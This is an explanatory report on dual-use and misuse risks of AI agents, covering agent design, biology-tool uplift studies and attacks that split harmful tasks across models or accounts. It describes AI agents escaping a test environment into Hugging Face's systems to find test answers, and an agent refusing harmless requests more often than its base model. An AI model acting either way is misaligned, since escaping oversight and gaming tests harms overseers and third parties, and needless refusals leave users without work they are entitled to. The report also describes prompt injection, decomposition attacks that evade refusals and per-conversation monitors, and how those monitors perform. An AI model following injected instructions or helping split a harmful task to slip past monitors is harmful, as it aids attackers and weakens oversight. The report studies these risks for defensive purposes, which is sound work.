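# Dual-Use and Misuse Risks of General-Purpose AI Agents

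## Agents, the layers they are built from, and what dual use means

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, with limited human direction. A language model alone takes in text and produces text, so it can draft an email or list flights to Barcelona, but it can't send the email or buy a ticket. An agent adds software that can do both. A general-purpose agent can take on many kinds of task, usually because it can run code, browse the web or operate a computer. Examples include Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, and Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released as a research preview in January 2025.

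A general-purpose agent will work for whoever gives it a task, and some of those people mean harm. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. How much harm an agent can add and who can prevent it depend on how the agent works and who runs its parts.

### The agent loop

An agent runs in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes this loop as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting, and repeating until the task is done or the agent needs a person's input. A program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools with the inputs each one takes. A tool is a function the agent can call to read data, analyse it or change something outside itself. The model replies with either text for the user or a tool call, which contains the tool's name and the values for its inputs. The program runs the call, adds the result to the conversation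 and sends the updated conversation back to the model, which picks the next step.

A tool chain is a sequence of steps in which each step uses the result of an earlier one. An agent differs from an ordinary script in that nobody writes its chain in advance. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that files receipts from a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, but the agent has no information about the cap. It might then ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive, and continue with a step nobody had planned.

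Agents differ in how much this loop lets them do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) distinguishes three properties that people often conflate. Autonomy is how long the agent runs without outside direction, and it depends on configuration. Siri checks with its user at most steps, while a user can set Claude Code to take many steps from a single prompt. Goal complexity is how well the agent breaks a large objective into parts and keeps track of them, which depends mainly on the model and its memory. The action space is what the agent can do in the world, which depends on its tools. The three properties therefore depend on different parts of the system, and different people may control those parts.

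### Four layers and who controls them

Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, a "harness", the tools and the environment in which the agent runs. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines the harness as the software scaffolding around a model. It is called agent software below. The environment is part of a wider layer, the deployment, which also includes the product through which users interact with the agent and the organisation that runs it.

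**The model.** The developer shapes the model through training. While running, the model receives only what the agent software passes to it: the request, standing instructions and the results of earlier calls. It blocks a harmful task by refusing. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), Operator refused 97% of the tasks in an internal test set of harms specific to agents, such as buying illicit goods. This caution also led it to refuse harmless requests more often than GPT-4o, the model underneath it. On OpenAI's standard test for needless refusals, Operator passed 55% of the time and GPT-4o 90%.

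A developer that runs the model on its own servers has a second check, because it can watch the traffic and cut a conversation off. But OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of instructions for software developers, warns that the monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may already be complete when the alarm comes, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. The page also tells developers to have the user or operator compare the agent's actions with the intended work. OpenAI needs their help because they know what the agent was supposed to do. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the developer loses this second check.

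**The agent software** may come from the model's developer, another company or the user. It holds the fullest record of any layer. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard most widely used to connect agents to tools, the application that hosts the model keeps the entire conversation, decides which tools to connect and enforces the user's consent. It can hold back any tool call until a person approves it. In Anthropic's own products, users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent can read a calendar freely but must ask before sending an invitation. Anthropic found that people sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval requests, and added a mode to Claude Code in which the user approves the whole plan at the start.

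These permissions protect the user, but they do much less to protect other people from the user, who can approve every step or write agent software that doesn't require approval.

**The tools.** A tool's maker might be a bank, a software company or a volunteer. Whoever operates the tool can reject a call or require a login, but has very little information on which to base that decision. Under MCP's design principles, a tool server, the program that offers tools to agents, should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. This is sound privacy engineering, since a hotel site doesn't need to read a guest's email, but it also leaves each tool's operator unable to tell what a call is for. That matters more as agents do more than read. By Stein's count, tools that change something outside the agent grew from 27% to 65% of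 tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

At the **deployment** layer, the organisation that offers the agent to its users decides who may log in and which accounts, files and websites the agent can reach. Anthropic points out that the same agent has different data, and different stakes, on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone. The deploying organisation may also know things that never enter the conversation, such as who the customer is and what the same account did last week. OpenAI relied heavily on this layer for Operator. It kept the agent away from certain websites, paused it on email sites whenever the user looked away, and planned automated and human review of use after release. OpenAI ran the model, the agent software and the deployment, as is common for big consumer products, but the websites on which Operator clicked belonged to others.

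### One booking, four partial views

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight from New York to Barcelona and five nights in a hotel for a total of no more than $1,500. The agent software sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model first searches for flights. In an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation, a flight-search tool requires a departure city, a destination and a date. The tool does not take the budget as an input because the model is responsible for staying within it. A hotel tool then receives a city and dates, but no information about the earlier flight search.

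In the search results, the model finds a flight at $900 and a room at $550, which together fit the limit, and calls a payment tool. If the settings require it, the agent software pauses here and shows the user the total. The payment service receives an amount and a payee, while the company that runs the product has the user's account, the permissions and perhaps a log.

No layer has both the user's purpose and every action taken to serve it. The model and the agent software have the most information, since they have the request and every call made in that conversation. But the request gives a budget and some dates but no reason for the trip. The traveller could be going to a wedding or to collect money from a fraud victim. If the user does give a reason, the model has no other evidence for it. The record also covers only that conversation, so if someone books the flight through one agent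 and the hotel through another, neither transcript will contain the whole trip. Even a single agent can divide a job among copies of itself, and Anthropic concedes that such work is "no longer neatly visible as a single thread of actions".

The payments industry has run into a version of this problem, because a seller approached by an agent wants to know whether a real customer is behind it. Google's aims for its agent payments protocol, AP2, include proving that a user authorised a particular purchase and making sure that the request reflects the user's "true intent", according to Axios' *Google's new plan to build trust in AI agents as personal shoppers* (2025). In an example from SiliconANGLE (2025), a user gives an agent the dates, place and budget for a trip, and the agent finds two bookings that fit and makes both at once with cryptographic signatures. The protocol requires two separate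 approvals from the user before any purchase. "Intent" here means what the customer wants to buy, so a fraudster can validly sign for a plane ticket without the airline learning the purpose of the trip.

### Dual use

A capability is dual-use if it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a security team looking for software flaws to repair does much of the same work as an intruder looking for a way in. OpenAI (2026) argued in July 2026 that models with advanced cyber skills need to help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do and understand how an attacker could link several weaknesses together. A model that can do this has the knowledge that an attacker wants. Defenders and attackers differ in whether they have permission to test the system and in what they do with the results, but a single request often shows neither.

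A single-purpose model can also be dual use. AlphaFold only predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Its predictions help drug researchers and could in principle help someone who wants to cause harm. That person would still need the skill to choose the input, interpret the output and carry out every other step of the project, which is a barrier to misuse separate from the model.

A general-purpose agent can take over some of those other steps, using AlphaFold as one tool among many. Before releasing Operator, OpenAI tested it on tasks that required outside resources, such as a biological design tool or a supplier. The agent ran an AlphaFold task correctly in 2 of 10 attempts and succeeded on 1% of the whole set. It failed largely because it misread long strings of letters on the screen. Those scores date from January 2025 and are no guide to what present agents can do, but the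 test is still a useful example of how to measure an agent's ability to operate somebody else's specialised tool.

New tools can also widen an agent's range of uses without any change to the model. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a tool for it, gives it a browser and a password, or lets it run code with the right credentials. A tool built only to transfer one cryptocurrency has few uses, good or bad, but the uses of a browser or code interpreter are open-ended, so an agent with either can do many things its developer never thought to test.

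### Misuse, hijacking and harm that nobody asked for

"Agent risk" often covers three different problems. OpenAI sorted them for Operator by whether the user, the website or the model is "misaligned", meaning at odds with what should happen.

Misuse is when a user asks an agent to do harm. In hijacking, which engineers call prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a website or email, and somebody else's agent reads and follows them. Anthropic's example is an email telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injections, and the agent's susceptibility fell from 62% with no defences to 23% in the final version. The model itself can also cause an agent to do harm that no one requested. When OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks, it made 13 errors, 5 of which were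 hard to reverse or possibly severe. One was a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

The most serious known example of such unrequested harm came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with safeguards reduced. Agents running on two of the models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for answers to the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and OpenAI's own reports. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed".

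Researchers classify these risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates malicious use from malfunctions and adds a third category, systemic risks, for effects on society such as those on the labour market. Stein counts hijacking as misuse, which is reasonable because a criminal is exploiting an agent. Still, it is useful to separate hijacking from other misuse because the remedies differ. OpenAI reported that asking the user to confirm important actions cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. Confirmation can also protect an honest user whose agent has been reading a poisoned web page, but it doesn't stop a fraudster, who will approve the action. The available measures against misuse by users are refusal by the model, limits on who gets access and to which tools, and monitoring for abuse.

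The eight cases that follow concern misuse and bear on three questions. The first is whether a person who chains models and tools together gains harmful abilities that the same parts would not supply one at a time. The second is how well a capability inventory can be converted into usage restrictions. A capability inventory is a structured list of what an agent, or a whole population of agents and tools, can do, and several organisations have begun to draw them up. Usage restrictions are limits on who may use a system, for what, with which tools or under what approval. The third question is how far anyone can rely on a system's intended purpose, the use its provider says it is for, which has legal force under the European Union's AI Act. A provider can describe a flight-search tool accurately in one line, but it is much less clear how far such a description can be relied on for an agent that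 runs whatever code it writes.

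## Biology tools and the general agents that can operate them

Users of single-purpose biological models such as AlphaFold have to do most of a project themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, that work often includes choosing the right tool, working from a command line, preparing inputs, writing scripts, interpreting technical output and combining several tools into one workflow.

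An agent that can search the literature and write code can attempt all of that. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites work in which agents built their own pipelines of biological models and designed working nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two ways this ability could add to misuse. An agent can lower the barrier to entry by letting people with less training use existing capabilities, or raise the ceiling of harm by helping an expert design something previously impractical. Lowering the barrier requires no advance in biology, so an agent can increase the risk from a tool that hasn't changed.

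### An index of biological tools

In September 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the team built it. The team defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and experiment planning, and found 1,131 tools through literature searches and expert suggestions. They narrowed these to 367 with potentially frontier capabilities, and then to 57 that covered a range of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities. They assessed each of the 57 for misusable capabilities and for maturity and availability, then combined the results into one score.

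Thirteen of the 57 tools fell into the top class, "Red", which signals high concern. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* confirms that number and puts another 15 in "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up. It recommends no immediate action for the remaining 29. The team deliberately picked advanced tools, so the 23% share in Red should not be read as an estimate for all 1,131 tools.

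An index like this inventories capabilities, and its classes are meant to help governments and developers decide where to act first. Acting on the Red class is difficult, though, because Bengio and colleagues report that 8 of its 13 tools (61.5%) are fully open source, and Zakaria points out that nobody can recall a tool after an open release. Bengio and colleagues also cite a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards. For most of the Red class, then, a restriction would have to apply to something other than the tool, such as the agent that operates it or the physical materials a design requires.

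The index also rates tools one at a time. Zakaria warns that the risk "fundamentally changes" once a tool is connected to general-purpose AI for planning, or built into an agent that automates the cycle of design and revision. A tool's rating can therefore go out of date when a better agent appears, even if the tool itself hasn't changed. RAND calls existing assessments "mostly static and descriptive" and is building an observatory to update the ratings continuously.

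### Whether agents can run the tools

RAND researchers Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tools from the index in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* They first gave agents running on seven leading models 61 questions about which tool suits a task. Each question had a multiple-choice and an open-ended version, and the agents could search the web. Many models scored at or near 80% on questions about an isolated function, such as designing a protein. All of them did worse on questions about a biological project with some risk. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also scored lower.

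The researchers then had agents operate two tools rated high priority in the index. Each agent had to navigate the tool's code, locate the right data and run a toy task. The agents could do this, but most could not do it consistently, and success depended on the protein involved. They often failed because they made mistakes in handling data or working autonomously. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help, so even an expert user might struggle to know what to tell the agent. Models with private weights frequently refused, particularly when a task involved viral proteins.

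These results are better than Operator's with AlphaFold in January 2025, although the tasks differ too much to show a trend. Nobody checked whether the protein designs would work. The study also included no novices, so it measured what agents can do but not how much a person would gain from having one.

### BioVeil MATRIX

In May 2026, a University of Texas at Austin team examined whether putting a model inside an agent changes what the model can do and which requests it will carry out (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026, *BioVeil MATRIX*). The team studied Biomni, a general-purpose biomedical agent, and K-Dense Analyst, a group of cooperating agents that analyses biological data.

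The cleaner of their two experiments held the model constant. The team tested the model, Biomni-R0, by itself and then inside the Biomni agent, which added planning, tools and web search. Both versions answered the biology and chemistry questions in WMDP, a benchmark that uses less dangerous questions as a proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons. The model alone answered 74.6% correctly, and the agent answered 78.5%.

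The agent corrected nearly half of the answers that the model alone had got wrong, or roughly 12 in every 100 questions. Since the net gain was only about 4 in 100, the agent must also have got about 8 wrong that the model alone had got right. The benchmark mainly tests factual knowledge, which a web search can supply, so it is a weak measure of what an agent adds to a long project.

The second experiment tested how fully AI systems would answer requests in ten misuse-relevant categories. The researchers gave the requests to the public versions of the two agentic systems and three ordinary chatbots, then scored each response from 0 to 3. Level 0 is a refusal or a redirection to safety, and level 1 is general education. Level 2 breaks the problem into abstract steps that nobody could directly carry out, while level 3 looks like the outline of a workable process.

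| | Evaluations | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agentic systems | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Three chatbots | 30 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The agentic systems never refused, while the chatbots refused 77% of the time. The cause of this gap is unclear. Provatas and colleagues suspect that an agent breaks a harmful request into pieces that each look acceptable, but they did not test this. They acknowledge that the agents' standing instructions or a lack of biology-specific checks could produce the same result. Unlike the WMDP comparison, the experiment did not test each agent against the model inside it. Results also varied among the chatbots, one of which gave five of the seven level 3 responses. That chatbot and both agentic systems had helped draft the requests, which may have biased the test towards requests they would answer.

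The scores also measure how far a response went, and the team tested none of the output in a laboratory, so a confident but wrong workflow could still score 3. The experiment is good evidence that two public biology agents lacked effective refusals in early 2026, but much weaker evidence that they would have helped anyone succeed.

The matrix that gives the paper its name lists 10 tactics and 22 techniques, from early information-gathering to the period after an attack. It is modelled on the catalogues that security teams use to describe hackers' behaviour, and it links each technique to possible countermeasures. Provatas and colleagues want agent software to check intermediate plans and handoffs between tools. They also want monitoring that can detect a harmful project split across sessions or accounts.

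### An illustrative calculation

Help with many stages of a project could matter more than excellent help with one, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a project has six independent stages, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance of completing all six is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. A single-purpose tool that makes one stage certain doubles the overall chance to 3.1%. An agent that raises every stage to 80% lifts the overall chance to 26%, about 17 times the starting figure.

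The 17-fold gain depends heavily on the assumptions, as the following variations show.

| Assumption | Without agent | With agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six independent stages, one attempt at each | 1.6% | 26% | 17 times |
| Two attempts at each stage | 18% | 78% | 4.4 times |
| Agent helps with only three of the stages | 1.6% | 6.4% | 4.1 times |
| One stage held at 5% for everyone | 0.16% | 1.6% | 10 times |
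| All stages succeed or fail together | 50% | 80% | 1.6 times |

The most doubtful assumption is that success at each stage is independent of success at the others. Care and a well-equipped laboratory tend to improve a person's results at every stage. In the extreme case, where a single factor determines success at all stages, the gains no longer multiply and the agent's advantage shrinks to that of a single stage.

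An agent may also help with only some stages. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the view that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. If three of the six stages depend on hands-on skill and the agent improves only the other three, the overall chance reaches 6.4%. Laboratory automation could ease that limit. The Frontier Model Forum expects cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for remote customers, to reduce the need for practical expertise.

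Materials can impose a tighter limit. Bengio and colleagues list equipment and regulated materials among the obstacles that some experts still consider serious for novices, and DNA synthesis companies can screen orders. If such controls hold the chance of success at one stage to 5%, an agent that raises the other five to 80% only returns the overall chance to its original 1.6%. One strong control can therefore cancel the agent's whole benefit, provided that nobody finds a way around it.

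### The dispute over uplift

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people perform with AI than with the internet alone. Early studies found little or none. In January 2024, RAND reported that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. That December, the review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that neither language models nor biological tools posed an immediate risk, and that much of the research was speculative or methodologically weak. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), from the US National Academies, found that biological models were still limited in predicting how pathogens cause disease.

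Meanwhile, the models' test scores were rising. According to METR (2026), by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Two studies published in February 2026 tested whether novices who use the models benefit from such knowledge, with very different results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. Those who could consult several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with the models also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The study was fairly small, with 57 participants, 47 of whom had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program.

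Its most relevant finding for agents is that the models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not making full use of the models. An agent does some of the work of choosing what to ask and applying the answer, so it could close part of that gap, at least for work done on a computer.

The sceptics' best evidence is a randomised laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The team ran it for Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model building a virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had leading models with their biological safety filters turned off. Nobody taught either group the procedures.

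Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few completions, the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, and tended to get further through each procedure. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered success, to 2.62.

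The trial also provides a rough check on the six-stage calculation. If gains multiplied across tasks, a factor of 1.42 on each of three tasks would make completing all three about 2.9 times as likely, but Hong and colleagues estimated a factor of 1.32 for the full sequence. The estimate is too uncertain to be conclusive, but it fits a project limited by its hardest step better than one in which every small improvement compounds.

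Defenders of the uplift concern have replied in two ways. The first reply attributes the trial's result to weaknesses in the 2025 models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 6 November 2026) describes an analysis of the participants' transcripts by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The models had frequently given wrong advice, including on which materials to use, and models from 2026 were more accurate. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same errors, so this part of the reply is well supported. A lack of hands-on skill therefore explains less of the trial's result than it first seemed to, but it would take another trial to establish that novices with newer models would succeed.

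The second reply is that hands-on skill was never much of a defence. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (28 October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak argued that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. They and their co-authors drew on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells in eight weeks without a teacher. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, as an attacker would need to.

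Both February studies tested novices, who may not be the most worrying users. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases. These cases don't prove that there was a weapons programme, but the scientists already had the training that novices in the trial lacked. In the six-stage example, a person who is certain to succeed at three hands-on stages starts with a 12.5% chance of overall success, and an agent that raises the chance of success at each of the other three stages to 80% increases the overall chance to 51%.

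If an agent can operate biology tools for someone who lacks the skill to use them, that lack of skill no longer protects against misuse, so DNA screening and controls over the agent matter more. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded screening can detect some sequences that AI has reworked, but that the methods will need constant revision. It also says safeguards inside individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them. For higher-risk work, it suggests extra authorisation, logging and human review, as well as monitoring of an agent's tool calls and the code it runs.

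## Models that pass safety tests alone and are misused in combination

Developers usually test models for misuse one at a time, giving each model harmful tasks and recording whether it refuses, fails or succeeds. But a person can use several language models for one job. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether two models could together complete a harmful task that neither completed alone, and found that they often could.

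### The 2024 experiment

A leading model can do hard tasks but refuses harmful ones, while a weaker open-weight model will often attempt a harmful task but lacks the skill to do it well. In many harmful projects, the hard part is harmless by itself and the harmful part is easy, so a person can give the hard part to the leading model and the harmful part to the weaker one. In a jailbreak, a user tricks a model into answering a request it should refuse. Here, the leading model's safeguards work as designed, and it never produces anything harmful.

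The UC Berkeley team used Anthropic's three Claude 3 models and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 as the strong models. The weak models were five open-weight language models from Meta and Mistral, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5.

For two of the four tasks, the researchers decided how to divide the work. In one, the strong model wrote an ordinary program and the weak model added a security flaw to it. In the other, DALL-E 3 drew an ordinary picture of an adult and Stable Diffusion turned it into a nude. There was no obvious way to divide the remaining two tasks, writing hacking scripts and writing tweets meant to turn a particular reader against a politician, so the researchers automated the division. The weak model proposed harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as worked examples.

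The weak models also tried each task alone, first from a single request and then with the task split into the same steps. The split version is a control, because smaller steps can help a weak model even without a stronger model. The table gives the success rates for one pair of models on each task.

| Task | Weak model | Weak model alone, one request | Weak model alone, work divided | Strong model alone | Pair |
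|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Llama 2 70B | 2% | 3% | 0% | 43% |
| Nude images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2% | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | 11% | 8% | 2% | 22% |
| Tweets aimed at one reader | Mistral 7B | 47% | 68% | 0% | 72% |
| Tweets aimed at two readers | Mistral 7B | 18% | 25% | 0% | 34% |

The strong model was DALL-E 3 for the images and Claude 3 Opus for everything else. Insecure code is the clearest case because Claude 3 Opus refused to write it and the Llama model was rarely good enough. The tweets are weaker evidence because, for a single reader, dividing the work raised Mistral 7B's score by 21 points without a strong model, and adding Claude 3 Opus raised it by only another 4.

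GPT-4 judged the code and the scripts and simulated the tweets' readers, so the tweet results don't measure real people's opinions. Claude 3 Opus generated the programming and hacking tasks. A lenient judge could have inflated all the scores, but it could only have produced the jump from 3% to 43% by favouring the pairs. More importantly, some of the weak models were hardly "safe" on their own. Mistral 7B wrote working insecure code 24% of the time, and combining it with Claude 3 Opus roughly doubled that to 50%.

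### Why clearing each part does not clear the whole

The experiment shows that a person can do harm using only models that have each passed safety tests.

1. Testers find no request that gets harmful output from the strong model, because it refuses.
2. They find no request that gets *working* harmful output from the weak model, because it lacks the skill.
3. A user sends the strong model a harmless request and receives a harmless but expert answer. The tests allow this, as they should.
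4. The user gives the weak model the harmful task together with that answer. The testers never tried this input, because it contains work that the weak model could not have produced.
5. The weak model succeeds. Both test results are still correct, and the pair has still done harm.

One of the two models passed the safety tests because it refused harmful requests, and the other because it wasn't capable of carrying them out. They can still be misused together, because the first has the capability and the second doesn't refuse.

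The argument shows that models that are safe alone can be dangerous together, but not that they usually are. The task must split into a hard step that looks harmless enough for the strong model to accept and a harmful step easy enough for the weak model to do. Testers could catch some cases by giving the weak model expert reference material. But they would have to keep repeating these tests because, as Jones and colleagues point out, each new model creates new combinations with those already available. A model that was safe at release can therefore become part of a dangerous pair a year later.

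*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines the same property for requests rather than models. A set of messages is harmful when their contents together amount to a harmful aim, even if no single message does. By that definition, this kind of misuse requires only one model, provided that it receives the pieces separately.

### Divided tasks on newer agents

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested agents on harmful tasks given either whole or split into smaller requests. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 tasks set in a simulated company with databases, file storage and chat. They include stealing data, falsifying audit records and altering invoices. GPT-4o wrote the smaller requests, about six per task. The researchers cleared the conversation between requests, as if each had come from a different account. Three separate safety filters, shown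 the smaller requests one at a time, labelled about 97% of them harmless.

The agents ran on seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight GLM-5.3. Six of the seven refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks but objected to some part of only 6% to 17% of the divided ones. Their rate of complete success rose from at most 3% on whole tasks to between 43% and 68% on divided ones. The seventh, a small open-weight coding model, refused whole tasks less often, and its success rate rose from 16% to 32%. When a divided attack failed, the agent had usually made a mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer attacks than two smaller models from the same companies, which the researchers attributed to overthinking.

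The weakness found in 2024 persists in much newer models, and in agents that act rather than just write. In DecompBench, a single agent carries out all the parts, so it does not repeat the original experiment. As a control, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed, which refused none of them but failed to complete any. They did not give it the divided tasks, so the study can't show how many of those it could have completed.

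An agent that can see all the parts of a harmful combination is more likely to notice their combined effect. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) examined skills (packaged abilities that users add to an agent) that are harmless alone but become harmful when one agent uses them together. The five models tested differed consistently in how readily they connected the skills. In some runs, a model's safety behaviour interrupted the work once the combined effect began to look like a security problem.

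### How much the strong model adds

Jones and colleagues compared each pair of models with each member working alone, but not with a weak model using a search engine or a textbook. In the insecure-code task, the strong model wrote an ordinary program, such as one that accepts file uploads. Textbooks and public code sites contain many similar programs, and a weak model given one of those might have done just as well.

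Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, showed that the concern is serious. They found that internet searches and open-weight models without safeguards were enough to solve most of the tasks in existing safety tests. An attack that succeeds on such tasks therefore reveals little about what the strong model contributed. They defined the strong model's contribution on a set of tasks T as

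Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the success rate when the attacker can use the strong model and r_weak is the weak model's success rate alone. To measure it, they generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept only those that strong models could answer, well-guarded models refused and weak models got wrong. Fifty biology questions survived.

When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the fifty questions correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. When a weak model broke each question into harmless ones, asked GPT-5 those and assembled an answer, the score rose to between 45% and 51%, depending on the method. The apparent gain of almost 50 points overstates the benefit of combining the models, because the questions are multiple choice and refusals count as wrong, so GPT-5 started below the level of guessing. The weak model alone scored near that level. If each question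 has four options, guessing would score 25%, and Δ is about 20 to 26 points.

That is still a substantial contribution, and it seems to come from the strong model's knowledge. Dividing up questions that the strong model was willing to answer directly made the results worse, so the extra steps were not helping by themselves. But the test had only fifty questions, and the answer key consisted of answers that three strong models agreed on. The team also screened the questions against weak models rather than a person with a search engine. Unlike the novice biology trials, which had internet-only groups, the study cannot show how much the strong model adds beyond internet access.

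For agents, a search engine is only part of the right comparison, because it can supply a missing fact but can't log in to a database and carry out six steps in order. The attacker's alternatives to a strong agent are using a weaker agent or doing the work by hand. In DecompBench, the small open-weight coding model completed 32% of the divided tasks, compared with 43% to 68% for the other six models, so a weaker agent can already do a good part of the same work. The study did not measure how much an attacker could do by hand.

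A weaker model trained on a strong model's answers can also keep the benefit after the strong model is no longer in use. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that training an open-weight model on harmless answers from a well-guarded model could close about 40% of the gap between it and an unrestricted leading model on chemical weapons tasks. Harmful training material worked better still, so they concluded that safeguards reduce the danger but do not remove it.

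### What a provider can notice

When no single request looks harmful, a provider has to look for a pattern across requests, and its chances of finding one depend on how much it can see at once. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. A standard safety filter reading single requests scored 0.60 on divided tasks, compared with 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training the filter on examples of divided tasks raised its score to 0.76.

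Looking at a user's whole history worked better. The researchers stored each user's most suspicious requests and had a larger model judge them together, which raised the model's score from 0.71 to 0.86. This method works only if the provider can link the requests to one person, and it produced more false alarms when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's history.

An attacker can instead spread the work over many accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built such an attack to test defences. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, directed agents running on the stronger GPT-5.2 without giving any of them the overall aim. By itself, gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises, but when directing the GPT-5.2 agents it solved 37% to 40%. This setup is closer to the original pairing than DecompBench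 is, except that here the weaker model directed the stronger one.

A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught nearly every attack contained in a single conversation but only 20% of those spread across accounts. The proposed alternative groups similar requests from different accounts and, when a group looks suspicious enough, uses a language model to judge the group as a whole. It caught the spread-out attacks about 30% earlier and caused almost no delay for 99% of traffic.

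A provider can therefore notice some of these patterns, at least in simulation. The simulated traffic contained 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and the advantage over a standard monitor shrank as the harmless share grew. The harmless share would probably be much larger on a real service. Providers also cannot see work done elsewhere. In the Berkeley experiment, the weak models ran on the researchers' own computers, so the strong model's provider would have had only the harmless half of the work to examine. At least one real attack system also mixes hosted and local models.

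### Is safety a property of a model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in March 2024 that safety mostly can't be judged by looking at a model. Their essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, uses phishing as an example. A scammer asks a model for an email about an urgent deadline with a link to click, like those offices send every day. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so the only way to ensure that a model never writes phishing emails is to have it refuse to write emails.

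They conclude that defences against misuse should mainly be outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences include email scanners and lists of dangerous sites. They allow a few exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse images. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but removed them because a model can't tell whether the person shown has agreed. A developer can still have a model refuse all nudity, which they consider a reasonable trade-off. DALL-E 3 refused it, but the Berkeley researchers still produced the images by using another model for the editing.

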